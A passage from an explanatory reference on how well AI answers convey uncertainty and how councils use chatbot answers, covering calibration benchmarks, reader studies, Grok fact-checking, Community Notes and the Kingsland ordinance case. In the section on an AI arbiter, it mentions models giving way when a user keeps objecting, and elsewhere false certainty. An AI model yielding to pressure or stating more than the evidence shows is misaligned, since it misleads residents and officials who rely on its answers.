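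The overall scores understate the problem because, except in the absent condition, they average calibration with faithfulness to the documents and impartiality, and impartiality was about 98%. Calibration alone, inferred from the published parts, was probably a little under 80% for vague evidence.

The judging has weaknesses too. All three judges agreed on about 92% of the calibration questions, but no human checked their verdicts. The instructions named the condition being graded, which makes the judges' task easier but also reveals what to expect. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had also written the vague passages.

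### Why a party's position is easier than an effect on bills

A party decides its own position, so one clear official statement is enough to establish it. No single document can establish how data centers affect bills, because even the best study gives a range of estimates and may not apply to the resident's utility. In Polistemics, an answer backed by clear evidence should contain no hedge, but an answer about bills should nearly always include at least a range.

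Conflicts between party positions also need different handling from conflicts between study estimates. If two passages give opposite positions for one party, a summary would be wrong to report a compromise between them, and Polistemics counts that as a failure. But if one good study estimates that bills rise by $3 and another estimates that they fall by $1, a weighted average may be the best answer.

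The Polistemics judges mark outside knowledge as a fault, but a summary about utility bills needs some, such as the fact that utilities spread the cost of a power plant over decades. Polistemics is good evidence that models often fail to notice when documents don't support a definite answer, but it doesn't measure whether they can tell a wide interval from a narrow one.

### Predicting success from the available evidence

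Li, Shung and Stadie trained models to judge whether they had enough evidence to answer. They gave a model the same question with different subsets of the documents, had it answer ten times from each subset, and counted how often it was right. Then they trained the model to predict that success rate before answering. The method, SuffiCE, reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60% on medical diagnoses and questions that require several facts from Wikipedia.

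Before training, confidence tended to rise with each relevant paragraph, even when the model still couldn't answer the question. On questions that needed three paragraphs in sequence, one model was 71% confident after the first two but answered only 6% of them correctly. After training, its confidence at that point was 16%.

In one medical case, a newborn had a blocked bowel. The untrained model was at least 96% confident in its diagnosis whatever evidence it had, but it was usually wrong until it received the biopsy. The trained model's confidence stayed near 50% with an X-ray and rose to 97% with the biopsy. For the resident's question, a fourth news story is like the second paragraph, and the utility's contract with the data center may be like the biopsy.

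The method requires known right answers, because otherwise nobody can count how often the model is correct. A tester could use older projects with well-measured effects, but few such projects exist. SuffiCE also measures the model's internal confidence, which users never see, so a model could be 16% confident and still write "bills will rise."

### Adding the same new evidence

Another test measures how much a model's answer changes after new evidence. A larger change indicates that the original answer rested on less evidence. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. Under a standard rule for someone who starts with no idea about the coin, the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 50% for both of them. After one more head, the first person's estimate rises to 60%, but the second's rises only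 to about 51%.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this on nine open-weight models. They described 64 coin tosses either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. Both descriptions contain the same evidence, so both should count as 64 tosses. The models treated the list as worth 20 to 53 tosses and the count as worth 9 to 151. Larger models were no more accurate. When a model first wrote out the counts as part of its reasoning, it treated either description as worth 58 to 67 tosses.

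A tester could do the same with studies of bills. Suppose a model estimates an increase of $3 a month from a pack of ten equally precise studies. The tester adds an eleventh that found a $1 decrease, and the model's estimate falls to $2 instead of the correct figure, calculated earlier, of about $2.64. If the model counts the ten old studies as n studies, the new average is (3n − 1) ÷ (n + 1). Setting that equal to 2 gives n = 3, so the model has treated ten studies as if they were three.

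Unlike coin tosses, studies aren't independent and equally informative. Two of the ten might use the same price records, which would make ten the wrong target. The wording of the question also changed the results. When a model was told the coin's probability, new tosses didn't change its answer to one question. With another question that had the same correct answer, the stated probability counted as much as 54 tosses.

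### Turning phrases into probabilities

SuffiCE and the coin test work with numbers, but an AI summary mostly uses words. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat a hedge as a spread of probabilities because readers interpret the same phrase differently. A single average would hide how much they differ. Suppose readers of "probably" put a claim's chance of being true at 60% on average. Under the curve the researchers use, most readers' estimates could fall between 53% and 67% if they agree closely, or between 40% and 80% if they agree only loosely.

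Researchers built a dictionary of phrases that express confidence or doubt by inserting each one into many statements and rating how confident the resulting sentences sounded. Their system estimates how often answers like a given one are right, looks up phrases that convey that probability and rewrites the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on standard question-and-answer tests.

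Three small language models produced the ratings, which the researchers compared with a set of human ratings. The method still assumes that the models' ratings of "probably" roughly match how residents understand the word. It also reduces every hedge to the chance that a statement is correct, but a phrase like "in the towns studied" changes the claim itself, so a probability can't fully represent it.

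### Expert ratings and later studies

Testers can also ask experts how much confidence an evidence pack supports. The climate test described earlier used confidence labels from U.S. National Climate Assessments. This method works even when the outcome is unknown, but it assumes that experts judge evidence well. In a small trial described earlier, three economists correctly predicted fewer than half of the results that differed between two settings. Energy economists may also have worked for utilities or their opponents, which could bias their ratings. Panel members should rate each pack independently before discussing it, and testers should publish how much the ratings differed.

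Igoe and colleagues also compared models with experts by having biologists rank kinds of evidence by relevance, then checking whether more relevant results had more effect on the models. The model that agreed best with the experts had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. We can't tell from that alone whether the model or the experts were wrong.

Each hypothesis in the same benchmark comes from a real experiment whose result the researchers withheld from the model. The main score compares the model's probability with that result, so it doesn't rely on experts. For bills, a tester could give the model only the studies available in 2024 and ask for the probability that a later study would find an increase.

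This assumes that the model never saw the later study in training, which is hard to verify. It also treats the later study's result as the truth. Suppose a data center really adds $4 a month, so a model's claim that it adds less than $5 is correct. If the later study has a standard error of $2, its estimate will exceed $5 about 31% of the time, and the tester will mark the claim as wrong. Such errors matter less in the biology benchmark, which has 6,000 test hypotheses, than in local policy, which might have a few dozen.

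Training on one subject may not help much with another. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. They warn that each area had equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, which may have made calibration easier to carry over. A model could learn to sound suitably cautious about electricity bills overall without being able to tell which claims need caution.

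### What readers take from a hedge

All of these methods measure the model or its text, but a hedge is well calibrated only if readers end up with about the confidence that the evidence supports. The resident votes, writes to the council or budgets for next winter according to what she believes after reading. If the evidence supports a probability of 20% and the summary says "may", but she takes that to mean 60%, she is three times as confident as she should be.

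Researchers can judge an answer by its effect on readers if they randomly assign people to different versions and compare the groups. Some readers will believe what they like, but random assignment makes them about equally common in each group. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, using subjects such as climate change and immigration. People's prior beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

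AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of research on communicating uncertainty reports that numerical uncertainty made people less confident in the number, as it should, without reducing their trust in the source. In a later experiment with 10,519 people, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found that giving a range for COVID-19 statistics slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source. These findings run against the fear of many officials and companies that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less.

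Earlier studies found more mixed reactions to ranges. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several studies, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. In small focus groups about mammography, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information. A range such as "between a $1 saving and a $7 increase" is probably easier to follow than a graph of relative risk, but someone should test it on residents.

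People tend to be too confident in AI answers when nothing warns them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. The readers' calibration error was much higher than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy, but the explanations didn't convey it to readers.

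Adding a label does little to fix that. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers had a high or low confidence label, such as "85%" or "30%". On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. A reader who took "30%" literally would have lowered the rating much more.

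One reason may be that users interpret the percentage differently. In interviews with eight users, some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its work. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

When participants learned that an answer was incorrect, their trust fell more if the answer had carried a high-confidence label. Warren and colleagues suggest that designers should lean toward caution. That is reasonable for a drug dose, but readers would learn nothing from a label that is always cautious.

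Hedges work better when they match the particular answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read messages from a partner in a puzzle task and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the partner was to have placed a piece correctly. The table shows four of the five versions.

| Message | How confident it seemed | Rating of correct moves minus rating of wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
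| Generic | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| Described the move | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| Self-hedged | 56.6 | 8.8 |

A test that measured only how cautious the messages sounded would have scored the last two versions almost the same, even though the first of them helped readers tell right moves from wrong ones three times as well. The self-hedged group was exploratory and had only 42 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Describing the move also helped a good deal without making the message seem less confident. That supports giving a resident the details of a study, not just the word "may".

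Readers also compare an answer with their own opinion. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people were more confident in their own answers than in the AI's, by 4.21 to 3.41 on a five-point scale. When the system marked uncertainty in individual reasoning steps, the gap narrowed because people trusted the AI slightly more and themselves slightly less. So a good hedge can increase trust in an AI system, and a test that requires every hedge to lower confidence would count that hedge as a failure.

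### A test for local policy questions

No published test combines these parts for questions like the resident's. The following sketch is this reference's own proposal.

A tester would start with about 40 questions on subjects such as data centers and bills, license plate cameras and theft, or bus lanes and shop sales. Each question would come with seven evidence packs. Invented names for towns and companies would keep models from relying on memory. For a question about a 20-megawatt data center, the packs might be:

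| Pack | Contents | How confidence should change |
|---|---|---|
| One study | The imagined 80-town study, with its estimate of $3 and interval from −$1 to $7 | Starting point |
| Ten studies | Nine more independent studies with similar results | Much more confident |
| Repetition | The one study and five news stories about it | No change |
| No study | News stories that quote a councilmember's guess | Much less confident |
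| New scope | The one study, but the question is about a 500-megawatt campus | Less confident |
| Conflict | The one study and an equally precise one that found a $3 decrease | Estimate near zero, with no gain in confidence |
| Forecast | A consultant's forecast that depends on a new power plant | Depends on whether the utility builds the plant |

Some packs could also swap the developer and the opponents, as in the swap test described earlier.

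Someone has to check the evidence packs before testing any model on them. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, audited a test about Mexican financial rules and found that 35 of its 135 evidence packs lacked some or all of the facts needed for the reference answer. Two models both failed the same 16 questions, and in every case the test was at fault. Usually, the models had accurately reported what the documents said. Removing the faulty items changed the statistical significance of 14 of the 55 comparisons between models. AI agents did this audit without expert review, so its labels may also contain errors. In a test of hedging, a model that correctly reports "no study covers this" could lose points because the tester wrongly thought the pack contained one.

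Next, five experts would read each pack, state a best estimate and give a range they are 80% sure contains the true effect. They would then write a short summary for residents. Some randomly chosen readers would get that summary, and others an AI system's answer. All the readers would give their own estimate and 80% range.

The main score is the width of the AI readers' range divided by the width of the expert-summary readers' range. A score near 1 means that the AI answer left readers about as confident as the experts' summary did. A score well below 1 indicates false certainty, and a score well above 1 indicates false uncertainty. People usually give ranges that are too narrow, and comparing two groups of readers helps account for this. The tester would compare the groups' best estimates separately, because an answer could lead readers to give a range of the right width around the wrong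 number.

Suppose a system gets the "new scope" pack and writes:

> Data centers raise household bills by about $3 a month, according to a study of 80 towns. The new campus may have a similar effect.

In this invented example, readers of the experts' summary give a typical range from a $1 saving to an $11 increase, a width of $12. Readers of the AI answer give $2 to $5, a width of $3. The score is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25, which indicates severe false certainty. The AI answer contains the word "may" and cites a real document, so it would pass a test that counts hedge words and probably a lenient citation audit.

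A revised answer says that the only study's results are also consistent with a small saving or a $7 increase, and that the study covered data centers far smaller than the campus. People who read this answer give a range from a $1 saving to an $8 increase. That range is $9 wide, so the score is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. If the tester counts anything from 0.67 to 1.5 as a match, this answer passes.

A system that always hedges by the same amount would fail. Suppose its readers end up with a $12 range whatever the pack contains. It would score 1 on the campus question, but 4 with ten consistent studies, where the experts' readers have a $3 range, and 0.4 with no study, where they have a $30 range. The tester should report the share of packs on which a system passes, because scores above and below 1 would partly cancel in an average, which could hide the failures.

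The experts could still be wrong, so a few packs should cover older projects whose effects researchers have since measured well. The tester can then check how often the experts' 80% ranges contained the measured effect.

### Models as judges

The full test would be expensive. If one system answers 40 questions, with seven packs for each question and three answers for each pack, it produces 840 answers. If 30 people read each answer and each person reads four, the test needs 6,300 people, somewhat more than Warren and colleagues recruited. Each additional system would require another 6,300.

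Language models could replace most of the readers, as in the work by Yeh and colleagues, but they may share the faults of the system they are grading. In the study described earlier, for example, ChatGPT-5 rated generic statements as much more credible than laypeople did. A model with that tendency could accept "Data centers raise household bills", and a panel of three such models might do so unanimously.

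A judge can also give different verdicts on the same question. Polistemics had each judge grade the impartiality questions three times. Depending on the judge, the repeated verdicts differed on 1.3% to 9.2% of the questions. Taking a majority reduces this random error, but it can't remove a mistake that all the judges make.

Having people check a sample of answers can partly correct for a model judge's errors. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 1,000 answers for false certainty. People check 100 of the flagged answers and confirm 62, then check 100 of the others and find 10 that the judge missed. The best estimate of the true number is 300 × 0.62 + 700 × 0.10, or 256. The tester would need a separate sample for each AI system, because the judge may miss more false certainty in one company's writing style than in another's. Without those samples, a difference between two systems' scores could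 reflect the judge's bias rather than how well each system matched its hedges to the evidence.

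## AI answers used to settle public disputes

Suppose the resident's neighbor reads an AI summary aloud at the council hearing and says it settles what will happen to bills. The summary might be well calibrated, giving a range and clearly stating its limits. But those hedges don't help if the people in the room hear only "bills won't go up much" and stop asking questions.

An arbiter is a source whose answer the parties to a dispute treat as final. Whether an AI system fills that role depends on how people use its answer. Suppose an AI system writes, "The campus probably won't raise bills much in the first two years." If a planner pastes that sentence into a staff report, the system is a drafter. If a councilmember reads it and then calls the utility to ask more, the system is an adviser. If a reporter uses it to check a $20 figure on a flyer, the system is a fact-checker, and whoever printed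 the flyer can still dispute the result. The system is an arbiter only if the developer and the project's opponents both accept its answer and stop arguing about bills.

Mistakes in an AI answer are hardest to catch when people use it to settle a dispute, because they have stopped looking for them, whereas a lawyer can later find the mistakes in a text that AI drafted.

### Asking Grok who is right

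The largest public record of people taking arguments to an AI system comes from X, where anyone can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and get a visible reply. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots (*@Grok Is This True?*). A later version of the paper lowered the count to 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren (2026, *Fact-check?*).

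Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, used a language model to sort 169,137 prompts from spring 2025 by purpose. It classified 17.8% as verification and 12.5% as "debate", a category that includes "Who is right?" but also whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer. The replies typically reached small audiences, and 76.8% of users tagged Grok only once.

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, go further, concluding from over a million posts that people frequently use Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in political debates. Their evidence is the subjects people raised and a reading of individual conversations. In one, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok picked Peter Obi. That user clearly wanted Grok to decide, but the example doesn't show that supporters of the other two candidates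 accepted its answer. Compared with people's posts in the same conversation, Grok's drew 37.5% fewer replies. Its answers may have ended some arguments, or few people may have cared what it wrote. Wack and Warren didn't observe whether users accepted Grok's answers either, so there is little evidence that Grok settles disputes, though there is good evidence that people ask it to.

Renault and colleagues also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Wack and Warren report that Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. An earlier version of the study, with 100 posts, put Grok at 54.5%, significantly below the fact-checkers' 64.0%. On these posts, Grok was about as good as a second fact-checker or somewhat worse, and the posts were hard enough that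 professionals often disagreed. Newer versions of Grok may do better.

Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of users who asked Perplexity. According to the abstract of *@Grok Is This True?*, the two bots gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. If each side in a dispute cites a different bot, they may also disagree about which bot to believe.

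The same paper reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. People's responses divided along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

### Notes that depend on human agreement

X also has Community Notes, in which volunteers propose short corrections or context for posts. X shows a note to everyone only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. They wrote 5% to 10% of publicly visible notes that autumn, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single AI writer produced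 52% of publicly visible notes in June 2026. They work on Community Notes and built that writer, so they have an interest in its success, but X publishes the underlying notes and ratings.

In an independent test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all found the AI notes more helpful on average, although the notes carried an AI label. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and smallest on the right.

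Those ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, and people can find a wrong note helpful. The advantage was clear for health claims and conspiracy theories, but small or absent for posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest that their writer does best where authoritative sources exist. No such source exists for the effect of an unbuilt campus on household bills, so the result may not carry over to the resident's question.

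Still, it is sensible for the AI system to propose an answer and for people who usually disagree to decide whether to use it. But this process is slow and covers few claims. Of 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about, only 3.3% had a displayed note when Wack and Warren checked. The typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which usually answered in about a minute. A council that has to vote the same evening will be tempted to use the faster system.

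Grok may also be weakening Community Notes, which is slower. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who estimated what participation in Community Notes would have been if X had never introduced Grok. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate in the three months after the launch. The estimate relies on a trend from only three earlier months, so something else may have caused part of the decline.

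### Santa Clara: an adviser at the meeting

Councilmembers have also used chatbots during meetings. In February 2025 Kelly Cox of Santa Clara, California, used ChatGPT to look for holes in contracts for the 2026 World Cup, according to Local News Matters. A month later Mayor Lisa Gillmor used it to research competitors of the merchandise company Fanatics and said she "loved" it.

Both officials used ChatGPT for advice. They could weigh it against the city attorney's, and nobody had agreed to be bound by it. Their colleague Suds Jain compared this to searching Google, which he sometimes does during meetings. Another councilmember, Kevin Park, who has worked as an engineer at AI companies, worried that an official who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether the answer is right.

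Park's objection is the stronger one for legal contracts. A search result usually takes the reader to a document with an author. A chatbot's list of "possible holes" may mix real problems with imaginary ones, and a councilmember has only a few minutes to tell them apart. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics told CBS News that imperfect technology combined with poor understanding of its limits "can really become a public danger." But nobody reported that the answers in Santa Clara were wrong or that they changed a vote.

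### Kingsland: a drafter behind the ordinance

Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance. He gave the journalist Steven Hsieh the full history of his free account, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. On December 23, 2025, Spell pasted in data center rules that DeKalb County was considering. Hsieh's report in Transformer quotes the prompt: "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in less than a minute.

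ChatGPT wrote most of the final document, including its standards for water and noise. The council passed it 3–0 in March 2026, after one member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had done it. The ordinance limited large data centers to light and heavy industrial zones, but Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) points out that Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial zone. Anyone who compared the draft with the city's code would have caught the mismatch. The term "heavy industrial" may have come from DeKalb's rules.

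The city had also held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Spell says this ordinance may not have needed one. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. In April the head of a local environmental group told Spell about the missing hearing. While working on an email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

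In May the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. Spell apologized in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight", according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The businessman withdrew his request after the commander of a nearby submarine base objected (The Current GA, 2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance (Downing, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, 2026).

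Spell chose the source text and the council voted, so ChatGPT did not decide the city's data center policy, though people could easily retell the story that way. The reports also describe no dispute in which two sides accepted ChatGPT's answer. The missing hearing was the city's own mistake, and towns make that mistake without chatbots. Jones County, also in Georgia, rescinded its data center ordinances in November 2025 over doubts that it had passed them legally, according to the state's public broadcaster (GPB, 2025).

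An AI draft can get little review. In the logs, ChatGPT offered to write the full text of an ordinance on water backflow, a fee resolution and a staff guide, and Spell answered "yes" each time. The city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual fee in the package should have been a one-time charge.

The Kingsland case doesn't show how common this is. Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments, and only Spell provided a nearly complete history. A more secretive official with the same habits would have stayed out of the news. Jeantet and Savarese (2023) reported in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* that a councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed only after the vote that ChatGPT had written an ordinance about stolen water meters.

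### The argument for an AI arbiter

Someone who wants an AI system to settle the factual part of a dispute could argue that the developer and the opponents have no source they both trust, and that the AI system is more accurate than their current sources, favors neither side, and gives answers anyone can check. On this argument, both sides should accept its answer about bills and spend the hearing on whether the project is worth having.

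Towns often lack a source that both sides trust. Developers and opponents doubt each other's consultants, and either may doubt a local paper that has taken a position. But people who distrust all of these won't necessarily trust a chatbot, as the split between Grok and Perplexity users suggests. In a data center dispute, opponents can also object that the companies behind the major chatbots need data centers. Defenders of using AI to settle disputes can point to Li and Bakker, whose AI-written notes did well with raters of all political leanings. That result makes it plausible that both sides would accept a particular AI answer after reading it, but it is weaker support for promising beforehand to accept whatever the answer turns out to be.

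The claim about accuracy depends on the alternatives. Local newspapers and consultants also err, and national outlets misreported a rise in wholesale prices as a rise in household bills. If an AI system makes fewer such errors than the town's usual sources, relying on it would be an improvement even if it is often wrong. The published tests don't show whether it does so on local questions. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. Nobody has curated the evidence on the resident's campus, and there is very little of it. A consultant can at least answer questions at the hearing, and may lose future work if the estimate is wrong.

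An AI system can't accurately settle a dispute over something the evidence leaves open. The accurate answer to the resident's question is that nobody knows how much the campus will change her bill, and that answer leaves the two sides still disagreeing. The system may end the argument by giving a firm figure, but it would be claiming more than anyone knows. It could reasonably settle narrower questions, such as whether the $37 in the opponents' flyer is a measurement or a forecast, or whether the developer's contract contains a minimum payment.

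Even-handedness is hard to judge from results. Both bots on X rated posts by Republicans as inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats, but professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters have shown the same pattern, so it may reflect the posts rather than the bots. In a town dispute, the more practical difficulty is how the question is worded. "Will the campus strain our grid?" and "Will the campus help pay for our grid?" invite different searches, and models can give way when a user keeps objecting. The parties could remove much of the problem by agreeing on the wording and the documents beforehand, though that would involve doing a good part of the fact-finding together.

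An answer is only as easy to check as its sources. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of Grok's answers linked to or named a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Defenders of using AI answers in disputes could fairly reply that other systems show more links, and that checking an answer takes less time than researching the question from scratch. Checking works well when the answer quotes a contract clause, but a dollar figure may take several steps to trace. Once both sides have traced it, they can rely on the original document. The AI system has then helped with the research, and neither side has had to accept its authority.

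### One error in many towns

A source that many towns share can also mislead them all at once. Suppose 40 towns face similar data center proposals, and each hires its own consultant, who has a 20% chance of being wrong about whether the project would raise or lower bills. If the consultants' errors are independent, about 8 towns get a wrong answer, and the chance that more than half do is about 1 in 200,000.

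Now suppose all 40 towns ask one AI system that has a 20% chance of making the same error everywhere. The average number of wrong answers is still 8, but there is a 20% chance that every town gets a wrong answer. The error would also be harder to notice. A town misled by its own consultant could see that most of its neighbors got a different answer, but if all the towns got the same wrong answer from the AI, comparing answers would seem to confirm it.

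Real cases fall between these extremes. Consultants often use the same models and data, so their errors aren't independent either. An AI system's answers vary from one run to the next, and different companies' systems often disagree. But thin evidence makes a shared error more likely. If a question has dozens of good studies, a slightly different search will probably find one that contradicts the mistake. With only one forecast available, every search that finds anything useful may return that forecast, and a system that misreads it may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks.

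### Answers that become sources

An AI answer can also become part of the evidence for later answers. Suppose a councilmember reads out an AI answer that misstates a forecast, saying data centers "have added up to $37 a month" to bills in Virginia. The clerk puts the sentence in the minutes, the local paper reports it, and a petition cites the minutes. A resident who later asks a chatbot could get an answer based on three local pages that repeat the error, one of them on the city's own website. Because models give extra weight to government sources and to repetition, the error could look better supported than the original forecast. Those three pages would have much less effect if hundreds of good pages covered the same question.

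In October 2025, an AI writer for Community Notes proposed a note saying that a current MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. The human check worked as designed, and raters never approved the note, but people shared screenshots of it. CJR reported that Senator Ted Cruz based a post, since deleted, on the false claim. The AI writer eventually corrected itself.

AI systems also already draw on text that other AI systems wrote, as the audit of four search systems and the answer about gold in license plate cameras showed. AI-written reference works, such as Grok's encyclopedia Grokipedia, could become another source of such text. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's entries on members of Congress and the UK Parliament tend to cite fewer high-quality sources and more low-quality ones than Wikipedia's.

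| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One system gives many people the same wrong answer | Observed | The gold in license plate cameras |
| Many towns act on the same wrong answer | Inferred | The 40-town example |
| People repeat an AI system's error in public | Observed | The Boston protest video |
| AI systems draw on AI-written pages | Observed | The audit of four search systems |
| An AI error enters a town's minutes, and a later summary repeats it | Inferred | The separate steps above |

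The inferred steps could happen under ordinary circumstances, but we can't infer from that how often they will. A researcher could look for them by searching council minutes for AI answers, then asking several chatbots about the same towns a few months later.

### The Munich ruling

*Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* describes a 2026 case about who is responsible for false AI summaries, in which the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop spreading claims about the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond or face fines of up to $285,000. When people searched Google for either name with the word "scam", an AI Overview accused the company of dubious business practices and described subscription traps. The system had confused the publishers with other companies.

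Search engines in Germany have generally had limited liability because they display what other people wrote. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because it combined and rewrote material into something new. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court rejected that argument and noted that the cited sources didn't support the accusations. Its reasoning casts doubt on how much a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" should protect a company.

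The ruling is a temporary injunction from one regional court, and Google plans to appeal. It concerns false statements that damage the reputation of identifiable businesses. An overview that falsely accused a named developer of cheating its customers would be a similar case, but one that told the resident her bill will rise by $37 a month would not, because that claim harms nobody's reputation, even if she bases her vote on it. The ruling also doesn't address whether an answer expresses the right amount of confidence, or how a council may use one.

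If other courts follow the Munich court, AI companies will have a stronger reason to avoid falsely accusing businesses than to avoid falsely reassuring readers about those businesses' projects. A cautious company might then make its summaries more favorable to developers than the evidence justifies. This is speculation, but a swap test could detect such a bias.

### Rules for a council

AI has better uses in a local dispute than deciding who is right. In October 2026, Brookings' *Could AI help communities navigate the data center boom?* proposed exploring whether AI could help communities that host data centers "reach better shared decisions". The proposal comes from a working group of 17 Rooms, an initiative Brookings helps run, and its aim leaves the decision with the community. For example, an AI system could go through 600 public comments and list the factual claims both sides accept,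 the ones they dispute, and the documents that would help settle each dispute. Residents could correct the list before the hearing, and an error in the list would do less damage than an error in an AI verdict.

People will bring AI answers to hearings anyway, so a council needs a way to handle them. City of San Jose's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* already make city staff responsible for anything they produce with AI, and require them to cite and record its use and keep a separate account for city work. That last rule would have made Kingsland's records easier to find. The following rules, which are this reference's own suggestion, extend the idea to answers that a council receives as evidence:

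1. Get the whole exchange, with the name of the system, the date and every follow-up question. An answer that came after five objections deserves less trust than the same answer to a neutral question.
2. Put the sources in the record alongside the answer. If a claim has no source, treat it as the opinion of the person who presented it.
3. Have someone open the source of any number that could affect the vote, and check whether it is a finding or a forecast, and for which place and year.
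4. Ask again in the other side's words and with a second system. Disagreement is a reason to look closer. Agreement is only weak confirmation, because both systems may have found the same page.
5. Let the other side respond before the vote, as it could to a consultant's report.
6. Write down in the minutes what staff found, and put any later correction on the same page.

A small town can't do all this for every remark at a hearing, and it doesn't need to. The third rule matters most, and for a single number it might take a staff member an hour. The sixth costs almost nothing. Minutes that read "AI analysis shows the project will raise bills by $37 a month" could mislead people and AI systems for years. A clerk could write this instead:

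> A resident read a chatbot answer, dated December 1, that gave an increase of $37 a month. Staff traced the figure to the high end of a forecast for Virginia in 2040 and found no study of a project this size.

An AI-written draft needs a different review because its errors may have nothing to do with evidence. Staff should tell the council which parts a chatbot wrote and what text it started from. Someone should compare each zone, fee and power in the draft with the town's existing code, and a lawyer should confirm which notices and hearings the law requires. In Kingsland, comparing the draft with the code would have revealed the missing industrial zone, and the legal review should have raised the question of a hearing before the vote.
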